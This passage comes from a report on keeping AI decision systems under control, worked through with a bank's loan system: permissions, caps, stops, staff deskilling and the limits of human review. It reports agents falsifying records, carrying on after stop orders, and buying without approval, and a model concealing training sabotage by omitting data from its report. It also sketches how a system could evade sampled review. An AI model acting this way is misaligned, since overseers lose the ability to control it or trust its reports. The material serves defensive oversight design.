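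The incidents of July 2026 offer some evidence for each side. AISI and OpenAI were both slow to grasp what their agents were doing, and if specialists in AI risk let their checks fall behind, an ordinary bank may too. But general network monitoring, a careful maintainer and Hugging Face's own defences stopped the agents, and these are the ordinary controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

Their position in 2026 is largely unchanged. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan says that gains in capability will take decades to affect the world because so many things have to go right first. He also says he is glad people are studying the gravest risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, he and Kapoor oppose extraordinary measures, such as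 restrictions on which models companies may release, and argue for making society more resilient instead. But they discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their forecast, since u will not fall unless somebody pays for better controls.

### Losing control when no decision goes wrong

If p is zero, the formula gives an expected harm of zero. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could still lose control of their future, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Companies and governments would hand one task after another to AI systems that did the work better or more cheaply. As these institutions came to need people less, people would have less influence over how the economy and the state are run. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone or seizing power, and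 without any single breakthrough.

Suppose a bank has used a perfectly honest loan system for ten years, and nobody there has judged a loan without it. The committee receives accurate reports but can no longer tell a good lending policy from a bad one, so it adopts whatever policy the system recommends. Under the formula, no decision is misdirected, because every loan matches the bank's stated intentions, even though those intentions now come from the system.

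This view differs from Apollo's on what p should count. Stix and colleagues consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, and leave human disempowerment out of their scale because it is so uncertain. Bengio and colleagues likewise concentrate on active loss of control and treat the passive kind separately. Kulveit and colleagues argue that delegation can do harm even when every system works as its operator intended. If they are right, a bank could remove all deception from its loan system and still end up unable to govern its lending.

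Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about L, particularly about how long a loss lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor find slow change reassuring because it gives institutions time to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues see it as part of the danger, because no single step is alarming enough to make anyone reverse it, and the people who might reverse the change lose influence as it proceeds.

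*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Workers who lose their income also buy less, and voters who are losing influence may resist while they still have some, so the process could stall well before it became irreversible. Whether it would stall depends on how much people are still able to do at that point. For a bank, the equivalent question is whether its staff could still run a week's lending without the system.

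## Limiting a system's authority and keeping the power to withdraw it

If a bank's staff could not handle a week's lending by hand, the bank has given its loan system more authority than any committee approved. This is easiest to prevent before the system starts work. The bank has to decide what the system may access or change, how much it may do unsupervised and how people would take the work back.

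*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., Apollo Research, 2025) gives a procedure for setting limits on a system's authority. The operator examines the deployment context, then the affordances, then the permissions, and repeats these steps when circumstances change.

### Why the procedure does not start with the system's honesty

Stix and colleagues think that nobody can yet say how likely a system is to deceive anyone well enough to act on the answer. Researchers disagree about which abilities and propensities would lead to a loss of control, which smaller skills make up each ability, and how much of each would be dangerous. They know even less about how several moderate abilities combine. Developers' thresholds differ too. For automated AI research, Anthropic's first threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial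 acceleration of AI progress, so a system could cross one and not the other.

The operator knows far more about the system's surroundings, and controls them. Stix and colleagues therefore ask the operator to assume that misalignment or a malfunction has already occurred, and to work out what could follow. In the formula for expected harm, this means leaving p alone and limiting N, u and L. If the bank's payment software caps the system's payments at $3 million a day, the bank cannot lose more than that in a day, even if the system misdirects every loan.

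The bank still needs a rough estimate of p to judge whether a limit is worth the lost business. But if the estimate is wrong, the limit also caps how much the mistake can cost.

### The procedure, step by step

The operator first describes the deployment context and decides whether it is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a failure would probably do severe harm and the work is so complex or fast that one failure could set off others before people react. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military use and AI research. Within military use, they count a system that helps to select targets as high-stakes, but not one that transliterates archived documents. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

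A system can be low-stakes even in a sector that European cybersecurity law lists as highly critical, such as banking, health or public administration. For example, a bank's system for telling customers when a branch opens is low-stakes. The loan system is high-stakes if a weekend of bad loans could use up the bank's capital. A new permission can also change whether a system is high-stakes, so the committee should reassess this after it has settled the permissions.

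Next, the bank lists everything the system could act on and what each would let it do. It should not count instructions as limits. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user told OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before irreversible actions. It could not have bought the item without a means of payment.

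The list should include access that nobody meant to give, such as the route to the internet through the software store in the Hugging Face attack. A technician can look for such access by logging in with the loan system's account and trying to do things the system should not be able to do.

Then the bank grants only the permissions the task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. The loan system's permissions might look like this.

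| What the system could use | What that would allow | The narrowest grant that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Customer files | Reading anyone's finances, or changing the figures behind a decision | Reading the files of current applicants, with no editing |
| The payment system | Sending money to anyone | Paying an approved applicant's verified account, up to a cap |
| Email | Promising terms, sending out private data or putting pressure on staff | Drafting letters for an officer to send |
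| Loan categories | Moving bad loans out of the default rate | None, since finance staff can assign the categories |
| The internet | Contacting outsiders or other agents | None, since staff can supply the credit data |

Stix and colleagues work through a similar exercise for an assistant that manages a person's email. They remove the permission to delete messages, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it. They let the assistant see when the user is busy but not why, and suggest that it might remember only the current conversation. Limiting its memory makes leaks less likely but the assistant less useful, so they leave that choice to the user.

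The final step is to set a date and conditions for review. Stix and colleagues recommend a reassessment at fixed intervals and whenever the risk changes, for example when a more capable model replaces the old one. A bank could also reassess when the number of loans jumps, the system gets a new tool, or officers who know the manual process leave. Permissions should expire on the review date unless the committee renews them, because they otherwise tend to stay in place until someone finds time to question them.

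Incidents should also trigger a review. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes the warning scale that the Institute for Security and Technology later applied to the summer's incidents. The scale runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, where corrections no longer work. Isolated incidents in real use are level 2, and similar incidents across several deployments are level 3. The signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The scale tracks AI systems in general, and a single bank should react sooner. One confirmed case of concealment is reason enough to make the loan system seek approval for every loan again, even if no money is missing.

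### Choosing the limits

When two actions would achieve the same result, the system should have permission to take the one that people can undo. For example, a bank can let a loan system make conditional offers, which the bank may withdraw until the customer signs, before letting it release money. Even an action the bank can reverse may do lasting harm to someone else. The bank can correct a wrong refusal with another letter, but a bakery that needed the loan may have closed by then.

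Caps on the value and rate of transactions limit how much damage a fault can do before somebody notices. Suppose a bank allows a system to lend up to $50,000 at a time and make 20 loans an hour. If a fault begins at six on Friday evening and staff return at six on Monday morning, the system can make 1,200 bad loans worth $60 million. If the bank also caps the total lent between staff checks at $3 million, it can lose at most $3 million over the weekend.

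A cap on single loans is easy to get around, because a system barred from lending $120,000 at once could make three loans of $40,000 to the same firm. The bank should also cap total lending to each borrower and each group of related borrowers. The payment software has to enforce these caps, since a cap in the system's instructions works only if the system follows it.

A delay before a decision takes effect gives people time to cancel it. This suits payments, which are easy to hold back and hard to recover. The value of a delay depends on how much checking happens during it. If the bank's alerts catch 60 per cent of faulty loans within four hours and 90 per cent within a day, a one-day delay can stop more of them than a four-hour delay, but it also makes every honest borrower wait a day. In an emergency department, where waiting is itself dangerous, a delay could do more harm than the errors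 it prevents.

Requiring a second approver takes more staff time, so this limit suits the few decisions that are large, unusual or impossible to undo. Both approvers should work from the applicant's own documents, because a misleading summary from the system can deceive them both.

The system should have no power over its own permissions, evaluation, logs or renewal, however much authority it has over loans. Every other limit depends on this one, because a cap doesn't restrict a system that can raise it. The payment software should keep the record of payments, since a system might learn to falsify its own records, as some agents tried to do in the Hugging Face case. The committee should get its default figures from staff outside the lending department. With those figures, it would have noticed that the "under restructuring" category was misleading, whether the system or the head of lending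 had proposed it.

A system can still persuade people to widen its limits. Stix and colleagues expect that future systems may do this with poorly informed users, and advise operators to consider whether a system should be able to request permissions at all. If the bank allows requests, they should go to someone who does not depend on the system to meet a target.

### Raising authority one level at a time

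The loan system should start with little authority and be given more only as evidence of its reliability grows. Each higher level of authority requires more evidence because people catch fewer of the system's failures. Suppose the bank makes 100,000 small business loans a year, loses $2,000 on each misdirected loan that nobody catches in time, and can tolerate an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The highest tolerable failure rate is then 0.0005 divided by u, the share of failures that nobody catches in time. The number of clean decisions needed to support that rate is about 3 divided by the rate, as it was for clean test runs.

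| What the system will do | Failures nobody catches in time | Clean decisions needed | What else the committee should see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 2% | 120 | Results on the bank's own past loans, including some from a recession |
| Propose, and a person approves | 10% | 600 | A comparison with officers who decided the same cases without seeing the system's advice |
| Decide, and a person reviews afterwards | 40% | 2,400 | A test of the caps and the stop, and a drill in which staff recovered a wrongly released payment |
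| Decide alone | 100% | 6,000 | Separate results for the largest loans, an outside audit, and proof that officers can run a week's lending by hand |

A decision counts as clean only if someone has checked it against independent records. The system's own report that nothing went wrong is not evidence. If the checks find one honest error, the number of decisions required rises from the 600 in the table to about 950. A deception should count for more than an honest error, because it also casts doubt on decisions that seemed clean.

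Even 6,000 clean decisions can mislead the committee, because the system made them while people were watching and might behave differently once they stop. The bank can reduce this risk by first extending authority to a small part of the work, such as 5 per cent of loans under $10,000, and checking a random sample afterwards without giving the system any sign of which loans are in it. It should also be much easier to lower the system's authority than to raise it. A phone call should be enough to lower it, even though raising it might take months of evidence and a committee vote.

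### A stop that works without the system's help

If the only way to stop a system is to tell it to stop, the operator is relying on its cooperation, and in staged tests some models carried on working. The bank should be able to cancel the system's credentials in the payment software, so that the software rejects any further requests. The stop must cover every account the system can use, including those of other agents, or the system may carry on as the agent on Discord did. The bank should also freeze payments the system has scheduled but not yet made.

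Someone with written authority to stop the system should be on duty whenever it is working. This person should not have to persuade the head of lending first, and should face no penalty for a reasonable false alarm. An organisation can have an early warning and a way to stop the system and still fail to use them, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

The more it costs to stop a system, the more evidence of a fault the bank should need before stopping it. Suppose stopping a real fault would save the bank $1 million. If officers can take over at once and the interruption costs $10,000, the bank should stop the system whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1 per cent. If nobody can take over and the interruption costs $300,000, the chance should be above 30 per cent. A good fallback therefore limits the damage after a stop and also lets the person on duty act on a weak suspicion,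 which may be all she has in the first hour.

Often she won't need to stop the system completely. If she suspects a fault in its restaurant loans, she can require approval for those and leave the rest alone.

### Can staff still do the work?

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, an endoscopist, uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who were used to this software performed without it.

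Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

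But other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and accept that this may have affected the result. They add that detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, and that some decline there was likely by chance alone.

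*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such deskilling and treats the Polish result as an early signal. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested for deskilling by following 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

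| Examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also had no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

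The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the fall in Poland. Together the studies show that unaided performance can decline within months, but not that this is usual or lasting. Neither study involved loan officers, whose work differs from watching a screen for small growths.

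The studies don't establish whether the Polish doctors lost a skill or a habit, and the remedy depends on which it was. An officer who is out of the habit might recover in a few days, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without AI. They recommend working regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

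A bank can follow this advice without waiting for those trials. It could have officers decide one application in 20 without seeing the system's output. At 100,000 loans a year, that would be 5,000 cases. This would keep the officers in practice, and comparing their decisions with the system's would supply many of the checked decisions that the committee needs before it raises the system's authority.

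The Polish figures also show why the bank should measure its officers' performance before the system arrives. The same doctors found adenomas most often before the software was introduced, less often on the trial's "on" days, and least often on its "off" days. Comparing only the "on" and "off" days would make the software seem helpful. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already become used to it. A bank that first measures its officers after a year with the loan system could overstate the system's benefit for the same reason.

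### Rehearsing the fallback and keeping a way out

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that research on loss of control has focused almost entirely on prevention and neglected response. The paper distinguishes incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all. Only investment made beforehand would help with the second kind. A bank moves from the first situation towards the second as its loan officers leave and nobody replaces them.

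Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calls for stronger safety cultures and for developers to build security into their designs. For *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, ran a simulated AI crisis four times with participants playing the president's national security advisers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that two such exercises at their institute revealed a gap in understanding of what a loss of control would involve.

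These plans concern national emergencies, but a bank can use the same method. A tabletop discussion shows whether people know who may stop the system, who tells customers and where the manual procedures are. To find out whether they can still do the work by hand, the bank has to switch the system off on an ordinary working day. If the system normally handles 400 applications a day and the officers manage 120, the fallback covers 30 per cent of the work, and the bank needs a rule for which applicants come first. The bank also learns how many more officers it would need for a month-long stop.

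The bank may need to leave the supplier, not just pause the system. Its contract should let it take its data, decision records and the instructions it wrote, in a form another supplier can use. The contract should also require notice before the supplier changes the model, and let the bank keep the old version while it tests the new one. The bank should be able to end the contract without penalty after a serious incident. A contract with a second supplier provides little protection if both suppliers build on the same base model.

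### The price of tight limits

All these limits have drawbacks, and the people affected are often not the people who set the limits. Delaying 100,000 loans by one day makes borrowers wait a combined 100,000 days, though most of them would have had no problem. If an accurate system may only advise, officers will make mistakes it could have prevented. Stix and colleagues accept that limits make a system less useful.

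Limits can also provide less safety than intended. Officers with too many drafts to sign may approve them as a formality. Staff who find the restrictions too slow may let the system use their own passwords, which gives it more access than a looser policy would have and leaves no record of that access.

These objections are strongest against limits that treat every decision alike. In the earlier example of a million decisions, 999,000 could each lose the bank $1,000 and the other 1,000 could each lose it $1 million. The large cases are 0.1 per cent of the total but account for about half of the possible loss. If a second approver spends an hour on each large case, the bank needs 1,000 hours of work a year. Spending five minutes on every case would take more than 83,000 hours and give the large ones less attention. The bank can let the system handle most small loans quickly, under a cap and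 with random checks, and keep people for the decisions that could lose the most money.

Claims about the benefits lost by limiting a system also need evidence. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from it in everyday practice. A hospital that restricted the software to less experienced doctors might give up very little. A supplier that wants the bank to drop a limit should be able to show, with results from the bank's own loans, which borrowers would gain and by how much.

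An organization may have to lift a limit on a system's authority when the benefit is real and large. A hospital short of specialists might reasonably accept a higher failure rate from a triage system than a well-staffed hospital would, because its patients would otherwise wait for hours. The committee that approves the change should still record what failure rate it is accepting, who agreed to it, and what would make it reverse the decision. A lender that puts off setting these terms until its competitors are approving loans in minutes will find it much harder to refuse a system more authority.

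## Making human review work

A second approver, a delay before payment and a random check afterwards all depend on somebody recognising a bad decision. In its plan for raising the loan system's authority, the bank assumed that officers who approve each draft miss 10 per cent of the failures. Recent experiments suggest that the true figure could be several times higher, even among skilled people who know the system makes mistakes.

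### How often people catch a wrong answer

Much of the recent evidence comes from doctors who had advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors, chosen at random, had access to the model's unaltered recommendations. The other half had access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

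Doctors given unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The drop on cases with flawed advice was probably larger, because only three of the second group's six cases had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group must have scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have read the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

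Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
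|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In both experiments, the researchers made 30 to 50 per cent of the later suggestions wrong, but an officer who reviews a good loan system might see one bad draft in a thousand. She has more reason to trust the system than the radiologists had, and may be less alert when it fails.

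Reviewers do better when they have first worked out their own answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone. The doctors then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with its cited sources, and could change their own. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of those 48 (65 per cent).

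Even these reviewers abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time. If the bank's officers missed 35 per cent of failures instead of 10 per cent, the system would need 2,100 clean decisions, rather than 600, before it could draft approvals.

People can also fail as reviewers by paying too little attention to the system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying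 on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no apparent difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever model gave it. With only two applicants to choose from, picking at random would have matched the advice half the time, so this was hardly automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission unit that presented the project, concluded that people largely ignored the advice. Participants had their own preferences, with 60 per cent favouring German applicants, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model from causing discrimination. A bank therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with a system as proof that its officers are correcting it.

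### Too little time and too much blame

A loan officer who signs 300 drafts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to read a summary but not to compare it with a year of bank statements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. The shortage of time therefore matters most for complicated loans, where an error is also easiest to hide.

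A bank may also make it safer for its loan reviewer to agree with the system. If she follows the system and a loan fails, she can point to its recommendation, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose a wrong override would harm her career four times as much as wrongly following the system. It is then in her interest to override only when she is more than 80 per cent sure the system is wrong. If the two mistakes cost the bank the same, it would want her to override whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure.

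The bank can reduce this difference by judging her on what she knew at the time and by making overrides and approvals take similar effort. A form that requires a written reason for an override but only a click for an approval increases the difference. Participants in Gaudeul's study also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which a bank can write with little effort.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against using a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for a system's decisions. It calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The reviewer takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation in the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

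### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

If reviewers fail this often, laws that require them may do harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions. Green argues that most research finds that people cannot do what such policies expect. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm because a safeguard appears to be in place, and hold its front-line staff responsible for the errors.

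Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. He says that adding a reviewer does not make an untrustworthy algorithm acceptable, but he does not conclude that algorithms should run without people or that governments should never use them.

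One reply is that there are reasons to involve people besides catching errors. *Better together* (2025), an article on fairness under the EU's AI Act, calls human involvement a normative and political choice, which could remain justified even if machines became able to do all the oversight. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes human judgement as indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. Both points can be right, but neither answers Green. A bank may want an officer to speak to every applicant it refuses, out of respect, but that doesn't justify assuming that she catches 90 per cent of errors.

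Later experiments mostly support him on the facts. In Chanda's study, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with CORA's help, but the study's counts imply that CORA's own answers were right in 87.5 per cent of the same decisions, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it. (The questions came from public collections, which may have been in the underlying model's training data.) *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises other randomised trials in which doctors with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

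Such averages are a poor reason for a bank worried about deception to remove the reviewer, because a deceptive system may be right in nearly every decision and wrong in the few that affect its own position. The case for review depends on whether people can catch those errors.

### When the system chooses the evidence

The systems in the experiments on faulty advice, including CORA, were not trying to mislead the reviewer. A deceptive system could choose what she sees, and CORA's citations show how much that matters. When CORA was wrong and doctors saw no support for its answer in the sources, they kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent). When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they did so in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent). The drop is large, although Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, and questions with convincing but misleading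 sources may have been harder anyway.

Asking the system to explain itself does not solve this, because the explanation comes from the same source as the advice. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of systematically biased advice on clinicians.

A system can also mislead reviewers by choosing which genuine documents to show them. Suppose a loan file holds 40 documents, four of which show that the applicant is in financial trouble, and the system attaches five reassuring ones to its draft. An officer who checks those five will find them authentic but see none of the four. If she picks five at random from the whole file, she has a 43 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. The bank would do better to set a standard list of documents for every applicant, such as the last year of bank statements and a credit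 report, and have its own staff get them directly from the issuers, so that officers can check the system's figures against evidence it neither wrote nor selected.

The same applies to the system's reports about its own work. When Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its sabotage of a training run in the test by Lynch and colleagues, the logs looked normal, but separate diagnostic measurements barely changed during training, as expected if the training was having no effect. The model's reasoning included the option of mentioning those measurements, but its report left them out on the grounds that the instructions asked only for a summary of operations.

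It admitted the interference only when the project lead asked for specific attestations, and a bank's committee can ask for them too. "Is this report accurate?" is easy to answer with a yes, even when every bad loan is in the "under restructuring" category. The committee can instead ask "Which loans more than 90 days overdue does the default rate exclude, and who decided to exclude them?", which can't be answered with a yes.

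A system can also lie in reply to a specific question, and one transcript can't show how often it would. But the bank can check a list of overdue loans against its payment records, whereas nobody can check a fact that a report never mentions. The questions also cover only what their writers thought to ask, so the committee should change some of them each year and have people outside the lending department write them.

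### Testing the reviewers

The bank can plant bad drafts to learn how many its officers recognise. Someone outside the department prepares the files, and the payment software blocks the payment if an officer approves one. Four planted cases in a daily sample of 200 would give 80 in four working weeks. If the officers catch 40, their true recognition rate is probably between 39 and 61 per cent.

Some planted cases should contain accurate figures that mislead, since officers who spot every arithmetical error may still miss a figure placed in a convenient category. The bank should also count how many sound drafts the officers reject, because otherwise they could get a perfect score by rejecting every draft.

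A more demanding test is a blind second decision, in which an officer decides from the original documents before she sees the system's answer. If that takes 30 minutes, two officers can make about 32 decisions a day, so the bank should use blind decisions mainly for large or unusual loans. Chanda's doctors also answered first and still gave up correct answers once they saw CORA's. The officer should therefore record her decision permanently, and a third person should settle any disagreement without knowing which answer came from the system.

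Disagreement between officers and the system does not by itself prove that the system is wrong. If two officers deciding the same ambiguous applications disagree in 15 per cent of cases, a 16 per cent disagreement rate between officers and the system is unremarkable. The bank needs to know how often officers disagree with each other before it can interpret how often they disagree with the system.

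Override rates take less work to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are bad, and each overrides 20, a rate of 2 per cent. One may have caught every bad draft, while the other may have overridden drafts at random, which would catch fewer than one bad draft on average.

The override rate is more useful when the bank compares it with the results from planted cases. If overrides fall from 4 to 1 per cent while officers catch as many planted cases as before, the system has probably improved. If they also catch fewer planted cases, they have probably stopped checking.

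### How many decisions people can check

Suppose a larger lender's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 833 hours a day and need about 104 reviewers, each working eight hours without a break. Checking a random sample of 2 per cent, or 200 decisions, would need about two reviewers.

If ten of the 10,000 decisions are bad, the sample has a 98 per cent chance of missing each one and a 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, chance of missing all ten. That leaves an 18 per cent chance that it includes at least one. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad decisions they see, their chance of finding one is lower still.

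| Bad decisions among the 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one if reviewers recognise all they see | Chance if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 149 | 95% | 78% |

Reviewers will eventually find a fault that produces ten bad decisions every day. If they recognise every bad decision they see, the lender has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 15 working days, by which time the system will have made 150. If they recognise only half, reaching the same chance takes 30 working days, and the system will have made 300. If the system misbehaves only on the day before a renewal vote, the chance of catching it stays at 18 per cent or less.

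Sampling also stops few bad decisions by itself, because a 2 per cent sample includes on average only one in 50 of them and the rest take effect. Sampling is meant to reveal that something is wrong, so the lender still needs to cap how much the system can lose in the meantime.

The lender could spend longer on fewer cases. The two reviewers would have time for only 100 ten-minute checks. Even if the extra time raised recognition from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of discovering each bad decision would fall from 1 to 0.9 per cent, so longer checks would not help with ordinary errors. But a deception that looks sound in a five-minute check will get through however many such checks the lender adds, so some checks should be long enough for reviewers to go back to the original documents.

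### Sampling by possible loss

A random sample is as likely to include a $1,000 loan as a $100,000 one. The lender can instead divide its 200 checks in proportion to the money at risk. Suppose its decisions fall into three groups, with total possible losses of $9 million, $9 million and $10 million. The last two columns show the chance that the sample includes at least one of ten bad decisions if all ten are in that row's group.

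| Possible loss on each loan | Loans a day | Checks in a typical random sample | Checks weighted by loss | Chance, random | Chance, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9,000 | 180 | 64 | 18% | 7% |
| $10,000 | 900 | 18 | 64 | 18% | 52% |
| $100,000 | 100 | 2 | 72 | 18% | over 99.9% |

With the same number of checks, the weighted sample covers 28 per cent of the money at risk instead of 2 per cent. This sample is a strong defence against a system that picks the largest loans to misdirect. But the large loans may take longer to check. If each takes 20 minutes, the daily work would require more than four reviewers instead of about two.

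The weighted sample is worse at finding faults in small loans, and a system that learned how the sample was weighted could confine its misconduct to those loans. Reserving a quarter of the checks for a purely random sample would limit this. The lender should also calculate the possible loss from its own records, since a system that supplies the figure could understate it to avoid review.

When possible loss determines which decisions are reviewed, it has to include harm to applicants. A wrongful refusal costs a bank only some interest, so counting only the bank's losses would leave refusals almost unchecked, even though a refusal can force a business to close. Appeals will reveal some of these mistakes, but only when applicants know enough to complain.

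Finally, the lender can't use the failure rate in a weighted sample as its overall failure rate. Reviewers check about one in 140 of the smallest loans, so each bad one they find represents about 140, while each bad one they find in the largest group represents only 1.4.

### A second AI system as reviewer

A second AI system could read all 10,000 decisions and pass suspicious ones to the two reviewers. Suppose it flags eight of the ten bad decisions and 1 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewers would then receive about 108 cases a day, eight of them bad. A random sample of 200 a day would include one bad decision every five days on average.

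That advantage disappears if both systems share the same faults. The second system might then flag only one of the ten bad decisions, and both systems would have approved the other nine. The reviewers would receive about 101 cases instead of 108, and nobody would notice the difference. They should therefore use their remaining 99 checks on a random sample of the unflagged decisions. Even if they recognise every bad decision they see, they would need about seven weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that both systems had missed.

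Some evidence suggests that machine checks can help human reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors with AI training on six cases. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice in each case, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors with this help scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

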